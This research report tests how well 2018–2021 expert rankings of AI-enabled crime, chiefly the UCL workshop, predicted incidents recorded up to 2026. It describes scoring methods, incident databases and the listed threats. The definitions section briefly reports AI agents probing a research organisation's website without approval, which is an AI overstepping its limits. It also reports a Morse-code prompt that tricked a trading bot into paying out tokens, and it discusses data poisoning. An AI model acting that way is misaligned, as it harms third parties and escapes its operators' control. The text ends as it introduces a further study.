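# How well expert rankings of AI misuse threats from around 2020 predicted what happened

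## Expert rankings, incident records and how to compare them

Between 2018 and 2021, several groups of researchers, officials and security specialists listed ways people might use artificial intelligence (AI) to do harm, and some ranked them by concern. Few documented cases existed then, so the groups relied mainly on judgement. Thousands of recorded cases now exist, so the rankings can be checked against them. The experts were broadly right about impersonation and tailored phishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular victim), which they ranked near the top and which became common. They have so far been wrong about driverless vehicles as weapons, and they gave little weight to fake sexual images, which spread early and widely.

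### Misuse, rankings and forecasts

Misuse means the deliberate use of AI, or a deliberate attack on an AI system, by a person or group in order to harm others or gain unlawfully. In May 2026, for example, scammers cloned a daughter's voice for a fake kidnapping call to a mother in California, and a user of the platform X reportedly wrote a prompt in Morse code that induced a trading bot to hand over $200,000 in tokens. Accidents, such as a robotaxi straying onto light-rail tracks, and carelessness, such as a lawyer filing citations that a chatbot invented, are not misuse. Atherton's (2026) quarterly review in *AI Incident Roundup* includes all four kinds of event, so a count of "AI incidents" is not a count of misuse. Some cases are hard to classify. In October 2026, AI agents run by the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation,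 without its approval. The agents did what an intruder would do, but they did it during a safety evaluation, and nothing suggests that anyone at the firm meant harm.

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting specialists' judgements when data are scarce. Organisers choose the specialists, put the same questions or scenarios to all of them, and combine their scores or orderings. Around 2020 there was little other basis for ranking AI misuse threats. In April 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) went through the main public collection of AI failures for *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* and found 92 incidents, of which 8 involved some malicious intent. In three of the eight, people manipulated a system into showing inappropriate content or producing hate speech. Two were hacks, one of a biometric check and one to steal cryptocurrency, and one was a fake video of a public official.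 In the last two, the malice was attributed to the software itself: a video game's AI that exploited a bug, and Wikipedia bots that kept undoing each other's edits. That leaves six cases of misuse in the sense used here, too few to derive a ranking of twenty threats.

A forecast names an event and the period it covers, and a good one adds a probability. Anyone can check it when that period ends. A ranking gives only an order, usually of concern, which combines how likely a threat is with how bad it would be. Suppose experts think threat A has a 5% chance of occurring and would do 100 units of harm, while threat B has a 90% chance and would do 2 units. Multiplying chance by harm gives 5 for A and 1.8 for B, so A ranks higher although B is eighteen times as likely. If B then happens and A does not, the experts have made no mistake, since they gave A only a 5% chance. The best documented ranking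 of the period combines feasibility with harm, criminal profit and difficulty of prevention in a similar way. Caldwell, Andrews, Tanay and Griffin of University College London (UCL) published it in August 2020, after a workshop in February 2019.

Warnings also affect the threats they describe. If banks read that voice cloning tops a list and stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, the threat may fade because they acted on a correct warning. A ranking of concern is therefore only partly a prediction. It is still fair to test it as one, within limits, because feasibility was one of the things the experts judged and readers of such lists wanted to know what was coming.

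### The technology from 2019 to 2026

Most of the rankings date from a time when convincing synthetic text and video existed but took some skill, money or permission to make. Software for swapping faces in video had been circulating since late 2017, when people began using the word "deepfake" for audio, images or video in which AI makes a person seem to say or do something they did not. In February 2019, the month of the UCL workshop, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a passage of text for several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI held back the largest version until November because it feared misuse. GPT-3 followed in 2020, at first only for approved users.

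That changed in 2022, when the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney opened to the public. A third, Stable Diffusion, came out in August as a file that anyone could download and run at home, where no company could enforce filters. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on 30 November. Cheap services that copy a voice from a short recording became popular in 2023.

In 2025 companies began to sell agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps by operating a browser, writing and running code or using other software. Criminals have since used them. Atherton's list of incidents for July 2026 includes an attack on a production database by a ransomware operator reportedly driven by a language model. Experts who scored the feasibility of machine-run hacking in 2019 had to imagine most of this.

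### Records of what happened

No authority counts AI misuse. What exists is a handful of partial records, each with its own blind spots.

Researchers use the AI Incident Database more than any other incident record. It is a public collection, run by a US non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, that aims to index harms and near harms from AI. Anyone can submit a report, usually a press article. Volunteer editors review the reports and group those about the same event under one incident number. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), which compares expert lists with recorded harms, counted 869 incidents from 4,406 media reports in January 2025, about five per incident. By mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on the database's front page was 1828.

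The number of recorded incidents has grown quickly, but the growth is hard to interpret because it reflects both more harm and more searching. Atherton's winter *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) covers 108 new incidents between November 2025 and January 2026. The figure for May to July was 148, and the numbering advanced by another 210 in the three and a half months after that. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, noted that the first ten months of 2025 had already brought more incidents than all of 2024. Atherton explains that reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led him to search local coverage and work backwards, which turned up a cluster of incidents. Judging by the titles in his list, 14 of the 25 incidents under political and influence operations for May to July concern Kosovo. This suggests that many small countries have similar cases that no editor has yet looked for,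 not that half the world's political deepfakes come from Kosovo.

Each incident also gets one number, regardless of its size. In one incident, scammers used an AI-made picture of a Florida couple's missing puppy to try to get a vet's fee from them. In another, prosecutors say 57 accused members of a romance fraud ring in Taiwan used voice-changing software to take at least NT$900 million (about $28 million) from more than 20,000 people. Double counting also happens, though less than in automated collections. Scammers tried the same trick on a second Florida family with a different dog, and that case has its own number even though the same scammers may have been responsible for both.

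Incident dates need more care than incident counts. Several of the incidents added to the database between May and July 2026 took place in 2023 or 2024. Another, in which a Somerset man lost £140,000 to a scam that used a deepfake of the money adviser Martin Lewis, is dated 1 January 2020. That date looks like a placeholder, and 2020 would be surprisingly early for this kind of fraud. If the date is wrong, relying on it could make the threat seem to have appeared years before it did. The database publishes a chart of reporting lag, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the figures for past years keep changing.

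The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger collection with far less human labour. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,565 entries at the start of December 2026. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups them into events and passes on those that involve AI, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where harm could plausibly follow. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event gets the label given to the majority of them. Finally, software compares each new summary with the ten most similar existing ones, and a model determines whether they describe the same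 event.

Two features of this procedure inflate the total. First, statements about AI's dangers can count as hazards. The entries for 2 December 2026 include Elon Musk's warnings about human extinction and a speech in which the Greek prime minister told students about deepfakes. Second, the system attaches articles to an event for only four days. The OECD says that later articles are likely to be filed as a separate event, so long court cases tend to reappear. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which was news in September 2025, has an entry dated December 2026, apparently because of a Croatian author's part in it. The monitor also misses whatever reputable news outlets do not print, and the OECD expects that it captures only a subset of cases. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the material into 14 themes and finds that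 some take a growing share of coverage while others come and go or decline. A theme's share can fall because there are fewer harms or because editors have lost interest.

Police and fraud statistics come from victims' reports instead of news coverage, and they give a better idea of scale. The largest relevant source is the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) labels 22,364 of 1,008,597 complaints (about 2%) as "AI related". These complaints account for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in losses (about 4%). The FBI did not use the label in 2023 or 2024, so the figures cannot show a trend.

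The label misses some frauds that used AI and may include some that did not. Victims of investment fraud reported $632 million in losses with an AI connection, against more than $8 billion for investment fraud as a whole, and the FBI takes the difference as a sign that many victims do not realise how far scammers used AI. Some surely do not, but much of the difference must also come from frauds that involved no AI. The label covers complaints that refer to AI, so it might include one about a bogus "AI trading platform" with no AI behind it. The FBI's breakdown by crime type accounts for only about 13,500 of the labelled complaints, and the remaining 8,900 or so appear under no listed crime.

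Most scam victims never report to the FBI. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 US adults and estimated that 15.1 million people lost money to a scam in 2025. Only 13% of the scams were reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, or to federal law enforcement, while 55% were reported to the victim's bank. As far as the victims' households could tell, 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake. If that share holds for all 15.1 million people, some 1.8 million Americans lost money to an AI-assisted scam in one year, about eighty times the number of labelled complaints to the FBI. The estimate is rough, since it rests on perhaps 500 scams and on people's ability to spot a fake, but no plausible correction would close that gap. The survey also shows that adding up different agencies' reports counts some scams twice. The FTC received reports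 of 10% of scams and federal law enforcement 7%, but only 13% went to at least one of them, so about 4% went to both.

British figures have the opposite strength and weakness. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) cites data from the fraud-prevention body Cifas showing that organisations filed more than 220,000 cases with the UK's National Fraud Database in the first half of 2026, a record for the first half of a year. Because firms file the cases, the total does not depend on victims' willingness to complain. But a total for all identity fraud and account takeover does not show how many culprits used AI.

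Child-protection hotlines collect reports on one group of threats, sexual images of minors. In the United States, online platforms must report such material, once they know of it, to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The hotline received 20.5 million reports in 2024, of which about 67,000 involved generative AI, up from 4,700 the year before. The law does not require platforms to search for the material, and a picture that stays on a teenager's phone or in an encrypted chat may never be discovered. One image that goes viral can set off thousands of reports, and the center now lets platforms bundle them. Hotline and police figures also overlap, since the FBI passed on more than 5,700 submissions about minors in sextortion cases to the center in 2025. Only 214 of the FBI's own complaints combined AI with crimes against children, so relying on a single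 record can badly understate a threat that appears far more often in another.

AI companies have evidence that nobody else has because they can see what their customers typed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all publish threat reports, in which their investigators describe accounts they have closed or attacks they have traced. OpenAI counted more than 40 networks that it had disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025. There is no combined total across the companies. The reports are detailed, but they are a poor sample because each company sees only its own services, catches only some offenders and picks which cases to publish. They also miss anyone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer. Other records can repeat the same cases. Microsoft's account of attackers who broke into Linux servers with a tool called CyberStrikeAI was covered in the news and then,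 in December 2026, added to the OECD monitor, so a careless tally would count one source as two independent ones.

### Coding extent and arrival

The records overlap and leave out so much that adding them up would produce a meaningless number. Coarse categories are safer, so this report assigns each threat one of four values for its extent, meaning how common it had become by December 2026.

| Extent | Test |
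|---|---|
| None | No documented case |
| Isolated | Fewer than ten documented cases |
| Repeated | Ten or more documented cases, from several countries |
| Widespread | Thousands of cases, or very large yearly losses, in official or other large datasets |

A case is an actual attempt at misuse, successful or not, so demonstrations by researchers and warnings by officials do not count. Ten cases from a single country are rated "isolated" until cases appear in other countries, unless a large dataset supports a rating of "widespread". This rule keeps clusters like the one in Kosovo from inflating a rating. The news-based databases are good evidence that a threat exists, but normally only police, survey and hotline figures can support a rating of "widespread".

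Arrival is the first period in which a threat reached "repeated": early (by 2021), middle (2022 to 2023), late (2024 to 2026) or not yet. Cases are dated by when they happened, even if an editor entered them much later. The periods follow the technology, with the middle one starting in 2022, when image generators and chatbots reached the public. Both codes were created for this report, and no database, police force or published study uses them. Setting the threshold at five cases or at fifty would move a few threats up or down. Because the values are ordered, they can later be compared with the experts' lists using a rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree.

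Parcel diversion, an invented threat, shows how the coding works. Thieves copy a customer's voice, call a courier firm and have valuable deliveries sent to another address. In 2020 a university team shows that the trick works, but this demonstration does not count. A court convicts one thief in 2021, and police in the same country describe three more cases in 2022. The total is then four, and the extent is "isolated". In 2023 newspapers in three countries carry nine stories, two of them about the same incident, so eight new cases bring the total to twelve. The extent is now "repeated", and the arrival is "middle". Three years later an association of insurers counts 6,000 such claims in a year, which raises the extent to "widespread" but does not change the arrival.

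Suppose that in 2027 an editor searches old local newspapers and finds nine forgotten cases from 2021 in two other countries. With the conviction, that makes ten by the end of 2021, and the arrival changes from "middle" to "early". Such revisions can only make arrival dates earlier, unless someone finds that an old case was a mistake. The recorded dates therefore tend to be too late, especially for harms that victims prefer to hide.

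The meaning of "not yet" depends on the forecast's horizon. A forecast from 2019 with a five-year horizon closed in 2024, and if the event had not occurred by then, the forecast was wrong. With a fifteen-year horizon, the same forecast stays open until 2034. At the end of 2026 about half of that time has passed, so the absence of cases counts against the experts without refuting them. How much it counts depends on how they expected the risk to develop. If they thought the threat was about equally likely to begin in any year, it has already failed to appear in half of the years when it could have. If they expected it only once some technology had matured, such as driverless cars that private buyers can own and tamper with, the absence of cases by 2026 is weak evidence. Later events can change a "not yet" but cannot reverse a finding that a threat has arrived, so a score from 2026 will be somewhat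 harsher on long-range warnings than one from 2034.

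## How the University College London workshop ranked AI crimes

The UCL ranking covers up to fifteen years from the workshop, until early 2034. Delegates compared the crimes with one another on four criteria, and the organisers combined the comparisons into a single ranking with their own formula. The organisers did not ask delegates for dates or probabilities. What the ranking predicts depends on how the comparisons and the formula worked.

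### From examples to scores

The organisers first collected examples from research papers, news reports, fiction and popular culture, using the last two as a guide to what people were worried about. They sorted the examples into three overlapping groups: ways to defeat an AI system, such as breaking into a phone that recognises its owner's face; AI that prevents crime, such as software that spots fraudulent trading; and AI that helps to commit it, such as blackmail with a deepfake. They also tagged each example with one or more of the technologies or weaknesses involved. They derived four themes for the workshop from these: patterns and predictions; fake content; snooping, biometrics and beating AI; and the autonomy of vehicles, robots and software. A threat did not have to be illegal in 2019 to count as a crime, since laws can change.

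Thirty-one delegates attended for two days. Fourteen were academics from UCL, Bristol and Sheffield. Ten came from the public sector, including the Home Office, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. Seven came from the private sector, including the British Retail Consortium and iProov, which sells face-verification software. Most delegates were based in Britain, but three from the private sector came from Poland. UCL's press release, *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), describes them as 31 people with expertise in AI. This overstates the group's AI expertise, since the academics included specialists in crime science and public policy, and many of the officials worked in policing, defence or government.

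Each theme opened with a briefing on the technology and on crimes it might make possible. The delegates then split into groups of four to six, each with a mix of backgrounds, and rated the crimes that belonged to the theme. They could add crimes of their own. Every group worked independently and rated each crime on four dimensions:

- Harm is damage to victims or to society, such as a financial loss or a loss of trust in public institutions. Terror counts as harm.
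- Criminal profit is how far the crime achieves the criminal's aim, which may be money but may also be terror, harm or a ruined reputation.
- Achievability is how feasible the crime is, given the readiness of the technology, criminals' access to it, and the difficulty of the engineering and data collection.
- Defeatability is how hard the crime is to prevent, detect or make unprofitable. Despite the name, a high score means that the crime is hard to stop. The organisers suggested asking whether a company such as Google could block it unobtrusively or whether every computer user in the world would need a biometric scanner.

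Groups had to judge harm as if the crime had succeeded. Achievability was a separate criterion, so giving a devastating attack a lower harm rating because it seemed unlikely to work would have counted that doubt twice.

The groups recorded their ratings with a simple form of q-sorting, a technique from psychology in which people place items on a grid of fixed shape. Each dimension had its own grid of 16 squares, arranged in seven columns with heights of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Delegates wrote each crime on a sticky note and placed it further to the right the worse they rated it on that dimension. They could rearrange the notes as new crimes came up. The method is quicker than putting every item in strict order, because people concentrate on the extremes and spend little time on fine distinctions in the middle.

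Because the grid's shape was fixed, a group that filled it had to put one crime at each end and four in the middle, whatever it thought of them. A crime in the middle column for harm could still be terrible, as long as it was no worse than most of the others. A group that thought every crime would soon be easy to commit could not record that view.

The grid also had only 16 squares, fewer than the twenty crimes on the final list. Unless groups put two notes on one square, the six groups together gave at most 96 of the 120 possible ratings on each dimension. At least a fifth of the ratings are therefore missing, and some crimes were rated by fewer groups than others.

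After the workshop the organisers scored the columns from −3 on the left to +3 on the right. They merged crimes they considered similar enough, such as "drone swarms" and "autonomous attack drones", and averaged the scores across groups. Then they standardised the averages within each dimension by subtracting the mean of all the crimes and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose four groups gave a hypothetical crime harm scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1, which average 2. If the mean harm score of all crimes is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 1.5, the standardised score is (2 − 0.05) / 1.5 = 1.3. Standardising puts the four dimensions on the same scale, so that none dominates merely because its scores are more spread out.

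### The severity score

The organisers combined the four standardised scores as follows:

severity = min[achievability + defeatability, harm + profit]

They used the first sum to measure how likely criminals are to carry out the crime successfully and the second to measure its impact. They took the smaller sum as the crime's severity. Two crimes with invented scores illustrate the effect.

| | Achievability | Defeatability | First sum | Harm | Profit | Second sum | Severity |
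|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime A | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Crime B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the organisers had added up all four scores, crime A would have come first, with 2.1 against 1.7 for crime B. Taking the minimum of the two sums puts crime B first, because both of its sums are reasonably high. The severity of crime A would stay at 0.4 even if its harm score rose from 1.3 to 3. Scores within the same sum can still offset each other. Crime A is easy to stop, but it is so easy to commit that its first sum is above zero.

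This makes the UCL ranking more like a forecast than a ranking by probability times harm would be. An improbable catastrophe cannot top the list, because a low first sum caps its severity. A high rank therefore implies that the delegates thought a crime both feasible and serious, and if the crime has not happened by the end of the horizon, that counts against their judgment. A low rank is harder to interpret, because the delegates may have thought the crime difficult, or they may have expected it to be common but do little damage.

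The formula counts profit as part of a crime's impact, but it arguably belongs under likelihood, since one would expect criminals to be drawn to crimes that pay. Harm and profit can also diverge sharply. UCL's Dawes Centre for Future Crime, which funded the AI workshop, was also behind an exercise on cryptocurrency fraud. *Cryptocurrencies and future financial crime* (Trozze, Kamps and colleagues, 2022) reports the results separately for each dimension. Participants ranked pump-and-dump schemes, in which fraudsters talk up a cheap asset and sell at the peak, among the most profitable and feasible threats, and also as the least harmful. Adding harm to profit would have given these schemes an unremarkable score and hidden the difference.

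Finally, the organisers sorted the crimes into eight levels that roughly formed a bell curve, to avoid suggesting more precision than they had.

### The twenty crimes

The paper's abstract and its account of the scoring both give the number of ranked crimes as eighteen, but its text describes twenty: six of high concern, eight of medium and six of low. Twenty is the better figure because it matches the crimes the paper names and discusses. UCL's press release also uses it.

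The paper's text ranks audio and video impersonation first and forgery last, and otherwise sorts the crimes only into tiers. Its summary chart shows eight levels as columns, which hold 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 of the twenty crimes. *Comparing the Relative Danger of AI-Aided Crimes*, a blog post from the IT services company Argentum IT, goes through the columns one by one and treats the crimes within each as equals. Clark (2020), in *Import AI 210*, a newsletter on AI research, lists the same top three and bottom three crimes.

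| Tier | Level | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | Audio/video impersonation |
| High | 7 | Tailored phishing; driverless vehicles as weapons |
| High | 6 | Disrupting AI-controlled systems; large-scale blackmail; AI-authored fake news |
| Medium | 5 | Military robots; snake oil; data poisoning; learning-based cyberattacks |
| Medium | 4 | Autonomous attack drones; online eviction; tricking face recognition; market bombing |
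| Low | 3 | Bias exploitation; burglar bots; evading AI detection |
| Low | 2 | AI-authored fake reviews; AI-assisted stalking |
| Low | 1 | Forgery |

The paper explains many of the ratings, but the organisers kept no systematic record of the discussions and relied on their own impressions of what delegates thought.

Impersonation scored high on all four dimensions, though lowest on profit, since individuals would be easier to defraud than institutions. Delegates imagined a caller who looks and sounds like an elderly couple's child and asks them for money, a fake voice on the phone requesting access to a secure system, and false footage of a public figure behaving disgracefully. According to *AI enabled future crime* (Greatrix, 2020), a blog post from UCL's policy unit, criminals in Mexico had already tried the first scheme with actors instead of software. Software could by then produce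 convincing scripted fakes, and the organisers expected interactive ones to follow. Researchers had had some success detecting fakes automatically, but this might not last, and the only effective defence might be for people to stop trusting what they see and hear. The organisers counted that distrust as a harm in itself, because it would make genuine evidence easier to dismiss.

Delegates rated attacks with driverless vehicles as highly achievable, highly harmful and, with terror as the aim, moderately profitable. One person could carry out several attacks at once without recruiting drivers. Delegates also thought these attacks fairly easy to stop, because the barriers that keep ordinary cars away from crowds would work just as well. The resulting low score for defeatability lowers the first sum, so the crime could reach the second-highest level only with a very high score for achievability.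 Yet according to the paper, fully driverless vehicles were not available and attackers would have to override extensive safety systems, which would make an attack harder than with a human driver. The high achievability rating makes sense only if delegates were thinking of the cars they expected later in the fifteen years.

In 2019, phishers could either write a careful message to one person or send a crude one to millions. AI could let them tailor messages on a large scale by drawing on each victim's social media, imitating the style of someone the victim trusted, and varying the wording to learn what worked. Delegates thought tailored phishing profitable, achievable and hard to stop, but only slightly more harmful than the average crime they ranked.

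The three crimes on the next level each had at least one weaker score. Disrupting AI-controlled systems covers attacks on software that runs power supplies, traffic, food logistics or financial transactions. Delegates rated it high for harm and profit and thought it hard to prevent, but they rated it lower for achievability because attackers would usually need detailed knowledge of the system or access to it. Large-scale blackmail means using AI to search social media, emails or browser histories for many people's vulnerabilities and write each person a suitable threat. Delegates rated its profit high but its harm only average. It would be hard to stop because victims would be reluctant to come forward, but it needed a lot of data and several AI techniques working together. AI-authored fake news scored above average on everything except profit. News of OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 broke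 during the workshop and seemed to confirm that the crime was achievable.

Clark noticed that delegates gave low achievability ratings to some crimes that depend on good machine-written text, and wondered how much GPT-2 and GPT-3 had changed this by August 2020. Large-scale blackmail was one such crime, but delegates rated phishing and fake news as more achievable than average.

Delegates thought most of the medium-tier crimes would be damaging or profitable but hard to carry out or easy to stop. Data poisoning means tampering with the examples from which an AI system learns, for example so that an airport scanner overlooks certain weapons. Delegates doubted that criminals could do this, since trusted data sources are hard to alter and many people check them. Market bombing, the use of AI-planned trades to damage a competitor, a currency or a whole economy, seemed even harder because it would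 require a lot of money and an accurate simulation of the market. Learning-based cyberattacks would probe many systems at once and attack each at its own weak point. Delegates considered them harmful and profitable but were less sure that they were achievable. These three ratings are predictions about feasibility that events can contradict.

Delegates ranked military robots in the hands of criminals or terrorists high for harm and profit, but they were mostly guessing because of secrecy about military technology. Autonomous attack drones could do great harm, especially in swarms, but physical barriers would often stop them. Delegates thought snake oil, the sale of worthless products as AI, was extremely achievable because it needs no working technology. It was also potentially very profitable, but buyers could protect themselves by learning more and checking what they were offered. The organisers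 conceded that snake oil was arguably not a use of AI for crime.

The other two medium crimes fell short on impact. Online eviction means shutting a person out of essential online services, for example by faking activity that breaks a site's rules. Delegates saw little profit in it except as an addition to other threats, such as extortion. Researchers had already demonstrated successful attacks on face recognition, but delegates rated the harm and profit from tricking it below average because they thought it would mostly enable small crimes.

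Delegates put several crimes in the low tier because they expected little damage from them. Bias exploitation means gaming an algorithm, for instance to push propaganda through YouTube's recommendations or a product up Google's results. The paper describes this as already widespread and often legal. People were already writing fake reviews by hand, and AI would make this more efficient, but a single campaign would do only small and local harm. Burglar bots, small robots that enter through a letterbox or cat flap to fetch keys or open a door, seemed more achievable than most robots, but they would enable only petty crime, and a letterbox cage would stop them. It would be unfair to treat the low rank of bias exploitation or fake reviews as a prediction that they would be rare.

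AI-assisted stalking, a broad category that included domestic abuse and coercive relationships, ranked low for a similar reason. Delegates gave it a low harm rating because each crime targets a single person and they saw no meaningful way to do it at scale, though the organisers stressed that such crimes are extremely damaging. The list has no separate entry for fake sexual images.

Delegates doubted that the remaining two crimes would work. Evading AI detection meant deceiving the software that police use to sift evidence, for example by altering pornographic images so that automated filters miss them. Delegates were not persuaded that this was achievable, but they agreed that it would be hard to stop if it were. Forgery meant selling fake art or music under false authorship. Software could already imitate the look of a great painter's work in a digital image, but producing a physical object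 that would fool an auction house was harder, and the art world had centuries of practice in catching forgers.

### The organisers' cautions

The organisers did not know how much weight each dimension should have, and called their formula only broadly indicative. Different weights can change the ranking. If defeatability counted half as much in the invented example above, crime A would score min(0.8, 1.7) = 0.8 and crime B would score min(0.7, 0.8) = 0.7, so A would move above B. Among the real crimes, driverless vehicles would be especially sensitive to such a change because their scores for achievability and defeatability were far apart.

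They also found the definitions too vague. Some crimes were narrow and specific, like burglar bots, while others, like the disruption of AI-controlled systems, covered a whole class of attacks. This made the crimes difficult to compare, although the coarse columns of the grid helped a little. The difference in breadth also makes it harder to check later whether the crimes happened, since a broad category counts as having happened if any one of its many forms does. The dimensions also meant different things for different crimes. The organisers gave the example of terrorism and embezzlement, whose "harm" and "profit" cannot really be measured on the same scale.

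The achievability ratings were also vague about time, which the paper does not discuss. Achievability included the readiness of the technology, but technology that was not ready in 2019 could be ready by 2034. Delegates seem to have rated driverless vehicles by what they expected and forgery by what software could do at the time. If so, the two ratings are not directly comparable, and part of the difference between them reflects the date delegates had in mind.

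The extent of agreement between the groups is only partly known. Six groups provided too little data for a detailed analysis, so the organisers reported averages and a simple measure of spread. The published paper, *AI-enabled future crime*, plots difficulty of defeat against harm or profit, with error bars showing the interquartile range, the span of the middle half of the groups' ratings. With six groups at most, one or two unusual ratings could noticeably widen a bar or shift an average.

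The organisers called their results "necessarily speculative" and said that they reflected the participants' knowledge, experience and priorities. They did not expect such exercises to produce a single correct list, and they saw other groups' exercises as complementary to their own.

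## What other experts and surveys put first between 2018 and 2021

Only one of the other best-known exercises from these years published a ranking of misuse threats. It put impersonation first and tailored phishing second, much as the UCL delegates did. The others produced lists of scenarios or survey results, which need different tests. Because a list has no order, one can check only whether its threats happened and whether it left out others that did. With a ranking, one can also check whether the order was right. Few experts made dated forecasts. One exception was in 2018, when several researchers bet on whether a political deepfake would reach a large audience by the end of the year.

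### The Oxford scenarios

In February 2017, two years before the UCL workshop, research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge held a two-day meeting in Oxford on "bad actor" risks in AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) combined the meeting's findings with conclusions from the team's own later research. The 36 listed participants included AI safety researchers, staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google, and academics who worked on cybersecurity, drones and the law of war. None gave a police force or government agency as an affiliation, unlike some participants in the UCL workshop.

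On the first day, participants heard briefings on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then discussed threats and possible defences in groups. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable, to help the authors decide what to concentrate on. The authors describe no vote on the threats, so their report has no "top threat" and the order of its scenarios is not a ranking.

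*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covers only deliberate attacks using technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. It leaves out indirect dangers such as mass unemployment. Unlike the UCL exercise, it gives governments a prominent place among the attackers, so some of its scenarios describe state repression rather than crime.

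The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence (2018) sorts 19 scenarios into three domains. The eight digital scenarios include automated phishing, faster discovery of software flaws, chatbots that negotiate with ransomware victims, and data poisoning. The five physical ones include terrorists using drones or driverless vehicles to deliver explosives and cause crashes, and swarms of cooperating robots. The six political ones include automated surveillance of dissidents, fake videos of state leaders, and propaganda tailored to individual voters in swing districts. Short stories illustrate some of the scenarios. In one, an assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot, which works alongside a ministry's own robots until it recognises the finance minister, then approaches and explodes.

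*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* stated that its scenarios were not definitive forecasts. Some might not be technically possible within five years, and others might be possible but never tried. The report is therefore not wrong just because one of its scenarios, in which a cleaning robot kills a minister, hasn't happened. A fairer test is how many of the 19 scenarios came true in some form and which common misuses they left out.

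The report does contain predictions, but at a more general level. Unless defenders prepared, Brundage and colleagues expected AI to change the threats in three ways:

- Existing threats would expand, because AI would make attacks cheaper. More people could carry them out, more often and against more targets.
- New threats would appear, either because AI could do what no human attacker could, such as imitate a stranger's voice, or because defenders' own AI systems had weaknesses to exploit.
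- The typical attack would change. It would be more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

Phishing is an example of the reasoning behind the first and third predictions. Like the UCL delegates two years later, the authors thought that with AI, attackers would no longer have to choose between sending a few careful messages and sending millions of crude ones. They said a rise in tailored phishing relative to other phishing would be a sign of this.

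Other parts of the forecast are harder to check. Investigators may never connect an untraceable attack with AI, so evidence for the prediction about tracing would tend to stay hidden. The forecast was also conditional on defences, so if a threat failed to grow, the authors could say that defenders had prepared.

The authors were more guarded about robots than about software, noting that much of robotics had changed far less over the previous decade than image recognition had. They still expected attackers with drones and other robots to gain an advantage over defenders in the near term, because the means of attack were spreading quickly while defences needed expensive equipment.

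The paper's five-year period, counted from publication, ended in February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT. Most of what happened between 2023 and 2026 therefore falls outside that period, so it can support the paper's reasoning but cannot show that the timing was right. The paper also applied the five years to the technology, and mostly used the word "soon" for the attacks themselves.

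### Lists from police and legal scholars

A team from the security company Trend Micro, the EU police agency Europol and UNICRI, a United Nations crime research institute, began by asking whether anyone had seen criminals abusing AI. In March 2020 they held a workshop with members of an international cybercrime taskforce, the International Criminal Court and Europol's advisory groups. The resulting report, *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), has one part on misuse for which there were documented cases or research and another on possible misuse for which there was no evidence yet.

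The team had little material for the first part. Much of what it covers on malicious software consists of demonstrations by security researchers, and the team called the use of AI in such software "still in its infancy". The second part is much more varied and includes phone scams in which the caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a stranded friend, road signs altered to confuse driverless cars, hijacked delivery drones, manipulation of trading algorithms, and ransomware that selects targets automatically. The team was especially struck by GPT-3, then a few months old, and thought its impact might make it "the next deepfake".

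Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol also asked why criminals had used deepfakes less than many people had expected. They suggested that platforms and users exposed fakes quickly, that a convincing video still took skill, and that older methods of fraud were cheaper and worked better. They expected these obstacles to shrink as the tools improved. They described seven future uses of deepfakes, numbered but not ranked, from disinformation and stock-market fraud to false evidence in court. One of the seven was sexual images of minors, including for blackmail. They also observed that deepfakes were already being used mainly to make pornography without the consent of the people shown.

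The team set no deadlines for its predictions. For example, it considered it safe to assume that criminals would "soon" obtain tiny drones that recognise a face and carry a gram of explosive. By December 2026 more than six years had passed, longer than "soon" usually means, but the report gives no date after which the prediction would count as false.

In their 2019 review of published research on AI crime, King, Aggarwal, Taddeo and Floridi grouped foreseeable offences under headings from criminal law: commerce and financial markets, drugs, offences against the person, sexual offences, and theft and fraud. They did not rank the offences, but their headings help identify what the other exercises left out. For example, the UCL ranking has no separate entry for sexual offences.

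### A ranking of threats to organisations

The closest counterpart to the UCL ranking is in *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations* (Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues, 2021), which covers attacks on companies, hospitals, government agencies and other organisations. The first version of the paper started from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the steps hackers take, from scouting a target to doing the damage. Five groups of academics searched the research literature for ways AI could help with each step and identified 33 "offensive AI capabilities", such as guessing passwords, hiding malicious code or imitating an employee's boss.

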